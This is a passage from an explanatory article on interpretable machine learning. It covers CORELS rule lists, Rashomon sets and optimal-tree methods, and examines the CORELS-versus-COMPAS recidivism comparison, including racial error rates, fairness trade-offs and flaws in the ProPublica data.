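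The certificate applies only to the training data. Short lists have little capacity to overfit, however, and on the recidivism data average accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point from training to test cases. Angelino and colleagues found that the lists varied more between training sets when λ was small.

The certificate also does not make a list fair or suitable for setting policy. The score counts every error equally, regardless of whom it affects or whether it is a missed case or a false alarm. The rules are not causal, so a rule that predicts a new charge for people with more than three prior offenses does not show whether detention or supervision would change their behavior.

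### The Rashomon set

Many other rule lists may also perform almost as well as the best one. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's.

Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, extended CORELS to find this whole set. Their program, CorelsEnum, keeps every list within the tolerance instead of only the best one. On the recidivism data, it took about 1,000 seconds to find 23,354 lists, each with at most two rules and a default. An earlier method, which ran CORELS repeatedly with some antecedents removed, found only 40 lists in 6,000 seconds.

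The tolerance of 15 percentage points makes the large number less impressive. In Angelino and colleagues' version of the data, 54% of people had no new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone comes within 15 points of the best list. The results for a tolerance of one point are more informative. One list in that set gave a different prediction from the best list for 11% of the people, and for 29% of the people, at least one list in the set did.

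A one-point gap in accuracy is smaller than the variation between test folds, so the data give little reason to prefer the certified list to these alternatives. Yet the prediction for more than a quarter of the people depends on which list is used. The certificate is still valid, but a person who receives an unfavorable prediction could reasonably ask why the court should use that list. On the other hand, a large Rashomon set lets users choose a list for other reasons, such as fairness or ease of use, with little loss of accuracy.

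### From lists to trees

Hu, Rudin and Seltzer extended the approach to decision trees in 2019, and Lin and colleagues introduced GOSDT, which beat CART on the Monk 2 benchmark, in 2020. Both methods penalize the number of leaves instead of the number of rules. Trees are harder to search than rule lists because both sides of a split can branch again. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. The main remedy is dynamic programming, which solves the problem once for each group of cases and reuses the answer wherever that group appears.

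Work on optimal rule lists has been sparser. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) presents a method for large data sets that learns from a random sample of the cases, with a guarantee on how far the result can be from the best list. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes methods from 2021 that translate the problem into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver. The methods minimize the total number of conditions, so a rule with two conditions counts more than a rule with one.

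*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exhaustive search for decision trees in which the risk falls along each path. Its program, GRAVITree, penalizes each split whose two sides both split again. A tree without such splits is a rule list, so a high enough penalty leaves only falling rule lists with one condition per rule. GRAVITree does not need antecedent mining, because it can branch where a list would need a rule with several conditions. It returns the whole Rashomon set within a chosen depth. The resulting trees predicted at least as well as falling rule lists and often needed fewer conditions to identify high-risk cases.

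Exact searches remain slow when there are many features. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) gave up the general guarantee for speed. For each possible split, PRAXIS quickly builds a reasonable tree on each side and discards the split if the result scores too badly. It can discard a split that it should have kept, because a quickly built tree may score worse than the best one. CORELS cannot eliminate the best list in this way, because its floors are never higher than the best achievable score.

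In practice it rarely does. Heile and colleagues compared it with an exact solver on up to 50 versions of their data sets, at three penalty levels. With a tolerance of 3%, PRAXIS found a tree with the best possible score every time. On every data set where they could check, it also recovered at least 98% of the Rashomon set on average. On a data set with 472 features about customers leaving a company, it took 35 seconds, while the exact method from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) took more than 34 hours. A modified version of PRAXIS is guaranteed to find every rule list in the Rashomon set that has one condition per rule, up to the chosen depth.

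Given these results, users may not need exact searches. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) points out that greedy methods are often optimal or close to it when the optimum is known, and predicts that better searches will struggle to beat them consistently. That fits the typical gap of one or two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees. But researchers needed the answers from exact methods to measure that gap and to confirm that PRAXIS finds the best trees.

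## CORELS against COMPAS, and the dispute over what the result shows

Angelino and colleagues mainly compared CORELS with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score already used in courts. Northpointe, now called equivant, makes COMPAS. Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer its questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of a new crime. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, matched two years of these scores to criminal records. Among people with no new charge in the following two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. The formula is secret, so outsiders could not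 tell why. Angelino and colleagues thought that anyone using COMPAS was assuming no transparent model would be accurate enough, and they set out to test that assumption.

### The accuracy test

The CORELS team used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people, 46% of whom had a new charge within two years, so predicting no new charge for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. Like ProPublica, the team counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. In ten-fold cross-validation, with about 690 people in each test fold, mean accuracy was 0.665 for CORELS and 0.660 for COMPAS, with standard deviations between folds of 0.018 and 0.019. The gap amounts to three or four people per fold, which could easily be chance.

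In seven of the ten folds, the best list had these three rules, though not always in this order:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict "yes".
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict "yes".
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict "yes".
- Otherwise, predict "no".

A 19-year-old man with no prior offenses matches the first rule, so the list predicts "yes". A 24-year-old man with three prior offenses matches none of the rules, so the list predicts "no". In the other three folds, the best list had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses, which would change the prediction for the 24-year-old to "yes". *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists*, the 2017 conference paper by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, gives a list that predicts "yes" for everyone aged 18 to 20. That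 list would flag a 19-year-old woman with no prior offenses, but the list above would not.

Even smaller lists did well. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offenses, CORELS found the same list in all ten folds, and its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS:

- If the person has more than three prior offenses, predict "yes".
- Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offenses, predict "yes".
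- Otherwise, predict "no".

With λ, the penalty per rule, raised to 0.02, the best list in every fold had a single rule, which predicted "yes" for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Two more rules would add 0.04 to the total penalty, so no three-rule list can have been more than four percentage points more accurate on the training data.

Other learning methods also tied with COMPAS. The team tested eight besides CORELS, including logistic regression, CART, random forests and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. However, they used default settings and gave these methods the same coarse categories as CORELS, with five brackets for age and four for prior offenses. A random forest with exact ages and counts might have done better.

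Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, their logistic regression with seven features was 66.6% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, and a version with only age and previous convictions did almost as well. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid suggested that COMPAS had reached a limit, because his more complicated algorithms never beat the two-feature version.

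Dressel and Farid also showed short descriptions of defendants to 400 people online, whose predictions were 62% accurate on average. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other data sets, so a tie in the Broward data may not hold elsewhere.

### Error rates by race

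ProPublica published the counts behind its analysis of 7,214 defendants. They give the following rates for black and white defendants, again counting medium and high scores as "yes":

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| New charge within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new charge | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new charge | 28% | 48% |
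| New charge, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica's often-repeated figure of 61% accuracy is actually the share of all flagged defendants who had a new charge. Overall accuracy was 65%.

ProPublica considered COMPAS biased because it wrongly flagged so many more black defendants. Northpointe replied that similar proportions of flagged defendants in each group reoffended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right, because their measures cannot both be equal when the groups reoffend at different rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) gives the formula that links them:

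false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of the group with a new charge, *v* is the share of flagged people with a new charge, and *m* is the share of people with a new charge whom the score missed. If *v* were 61% and *m* were 37% for both groups, the actual values of *p* would still produce a false positive rate of 43% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The formula holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a rule list's.

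CORELS had much the same pattern of errors as COMPAS. When Angelino and colleagues added race to the features, none of the best lists used it. They suggested an explanation for the errors that applies to both models: black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white defendants. This explanation depends on the records accurately reflecting what people did. If police were more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, both the prior offenses and the new charges would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Angelino and colleagues claimed only that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see its rules, not that their lists were fair.

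ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offenses. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, objected that this adjustment made a wrong assumption about age. They looked at the lowest raw COMPAS score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history. Northpointe's documentation described a straight-line relationship, but the lowest scores followed a curve. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They could not confirm their reconstruction because only Northpointe has the formula. They also found that a model using age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

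FairCORELS, introduced by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues in 2019, lets the user limit such disparities. The user chooses a measure of fairness, such as the gap in false positive rates between two groups, and sets a maximum for it. The program then looks for the most accurate list within that limit. The limit complicates the search, because some of the shortcuts in CORELS could now discard the best list that meets it. For example, CORELS keeps only the most accurate order of a given set of antecedents, but that order may exceed the limit when another does not. The formula above still applies to FairCORELS, so narrowing one gap may widen another.

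### Ranking, local training and flawed data

Measuring accuracy at one cut-off discards much of the information in a ten-point score, because it treats a 5 the same as a 10. A court that wants to supervise only the riskiest defendants needs a score that ranks defendants well. ProPublica found that the ten-point score put pairs of defendants in the right order 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the three bands. Angelino and colleagues did not report an equivalent figure for their lists, which sort people into only four or five groups. Their test therefore does not show whether COMPAS ranks defendants better than the lists do.

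The vendor, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their two-feature model on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. It also took the model's tie with COMPAS as evidence that COMPAS predicts well. Cross-validation protects the CORELS result against ordinary overfitting, but the lists had a local advantage over COMPAS, as the stroke list did over CHADS2, because they were trained on people from the same county and period as the test cases.

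A county could also train a model on its own records, though. *Interpretable, Fair & Accurate Machine Learning for Crim. Recid. Prediction* (2020), a later study from Rudin's group, recommends training separate models for different places. Local training is therefore a real advantage of easily trained models, but it makes the test a poor guide to how a list trained on Broward data would perform in another county.

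*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a more serious problem in the data themselves. ProPublica dropped people without a new charge if their records covered less than two years, but kept people with a new charge regardless. As a result, it kept over 40% more people with a new charge than it should have. Applying the two-year cut-off to everyone lowers the share with a new charge from 45% to about 36%.

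CORELS learned from the same records, so the error affects its test too. At the corrected rate, always answering "no" would be right 64% of the time. If COMPAS's error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would still be about 66%, only two percentage points higher. A list trained on the corrected data might have different rules, and we can't tell from Angelino and colleagues' figures whether it would still tie with COMPAS.

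Other errors come from matching people by name and date of birth. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75% of them. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues object more broadly to using such records as a benchmark without considering how the justice system produced them. A new charge also depends on whether police detect a crime and prosecutors pursue it, so a model that predicts charges well may predict crime less well.

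### How many questions, and how secret?

Angelino and colleagues criticized COMPAS for asking more than 130 questions, some of them about poverty or whether a parent had been in jail. They argued that long questionnaires make mistakes more likely, since officials had miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment, a transparent score with nine factors. They also argued that the extra questions had not made COMPAS more accurate than simple models.

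The vendor answered that most of the questions belong to a separate assessment of defendants' needs and that the risk score "has six inputs only". Rudin and colleagues worked out from the company's documentation that the general recidivism score uses current age, age at first arrest and three subscales. The subscales combine 26 items: four on criminal involvement, twelve on work and education and ten on substance abuse. The company probably counts each subscale as one input, although that would make five inputs rather than six. The relevant comparison is therefore between two or three features and a few dozen pieces of information, not 137.

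Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied to Rudin and colleagues on Northpointe's behalf, and the exchange continued in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza accused Rudin's group of confusing complexity with secrecy and said that a branch-and-bound search is not simple. Rudin's group replied that only the finished model needs to be simple, whatever method produced it. They are right on this point, since a defendant can check a three-rule list without knowing how CORELS found it.

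Jackson and Mendoza also said that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that defendants do not. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores because the scores were only advisory. But a judge who does not know how much weight a score gives to age cannot easily adjust it for something it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment program.

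According to the company, COMPAS is itself a logistic regression with a small set of transformed features. If so, it is a black box because it is secret rather than complex. This strengthens the case against paying for it, since academics could build and publish a similar model. But it also means that CORELS tied with another fairly simple model, so the result is not evidence that simple models can match complex ones.

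### From COMPAS to other high-stakes decisions

The evidence that COMPAS adds no accuracy in Broward County is fairly good, at least for yes-or-no predictions on ProPublica's version of the data. CORELS, Dressel and Farid's logistic regression and the standard learning methods all matched its accuracy. Showing whether simple models are good enough for high-stakes decisions in general would require other data and comparisons with models that are actually complex.

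Some later studies provide this. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* compared models on six types of crime over two time spans. Several interpretable models predicted as well as black-box models and were more accurate than both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing near-optimal models, found that decision trees with few leaves did about as well as more complex ones on test cases from the COMPAS data.

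*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compared RisCanvi, a risk tool from the Catalan prison system, with two other methods. SLIM, from Rudin's group, learns a points score, and CatBoost combines many decision trees. Both reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on people who reoffended and on those who did not) of about 70% and missed far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi. A version of SLIM that also searched for fair models found one whose score was within 1% of the best and whose error rates differed by at most 5% between any two subgroups on the test data.

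Angelino and colleagues also tested CORELS on 325,800 stops in New York between 2008 and 2012 in which police suspected someone of carrying a weapon and frisked or searched them. Police found a weapon in 3.3% of these stops. One of the lists predicted a weapon if the officer had seen a suspicious object or the stop was on transit authority property, and otherwise predicted none.

The competing model was a points score by Sharad Goel and colleagues, which gave three points for a suspicious object and one each for a suspicious bulge and for sights and sounds of criminal activity. On average, every type of CORELS list recovered at least 40% of the weapons while flagging under 25% of the stops. With a threshold of two or more, the points score recovered less than 25% of the weapons. With a threshold of one, it recovered about as many as the best lists but flagged over 30% of the stops. The comparison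 was between simple models and did not cover racial disparities, which Goel and colleagues had tried to reduce. The data also include only people police had already chosen to search.

Accuracy is not the only requirement in such decisions. Rudin and colleagues said they were not recommending the CORELS recidivism list for use, and that no decision about bail, sentencing or parole should depend only on age and criminal history. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tested whether COMPAS predicts new offenses better than it predicts whether someone is under 25, and could not establish that it does. The result was the same for an ordinary logistic regression on the same data. This is unsurprising for a model that uses age as an input, but it matters to a 19-year-old man with no prior offenses, whom the CORELS list flags for his age and sex alone.
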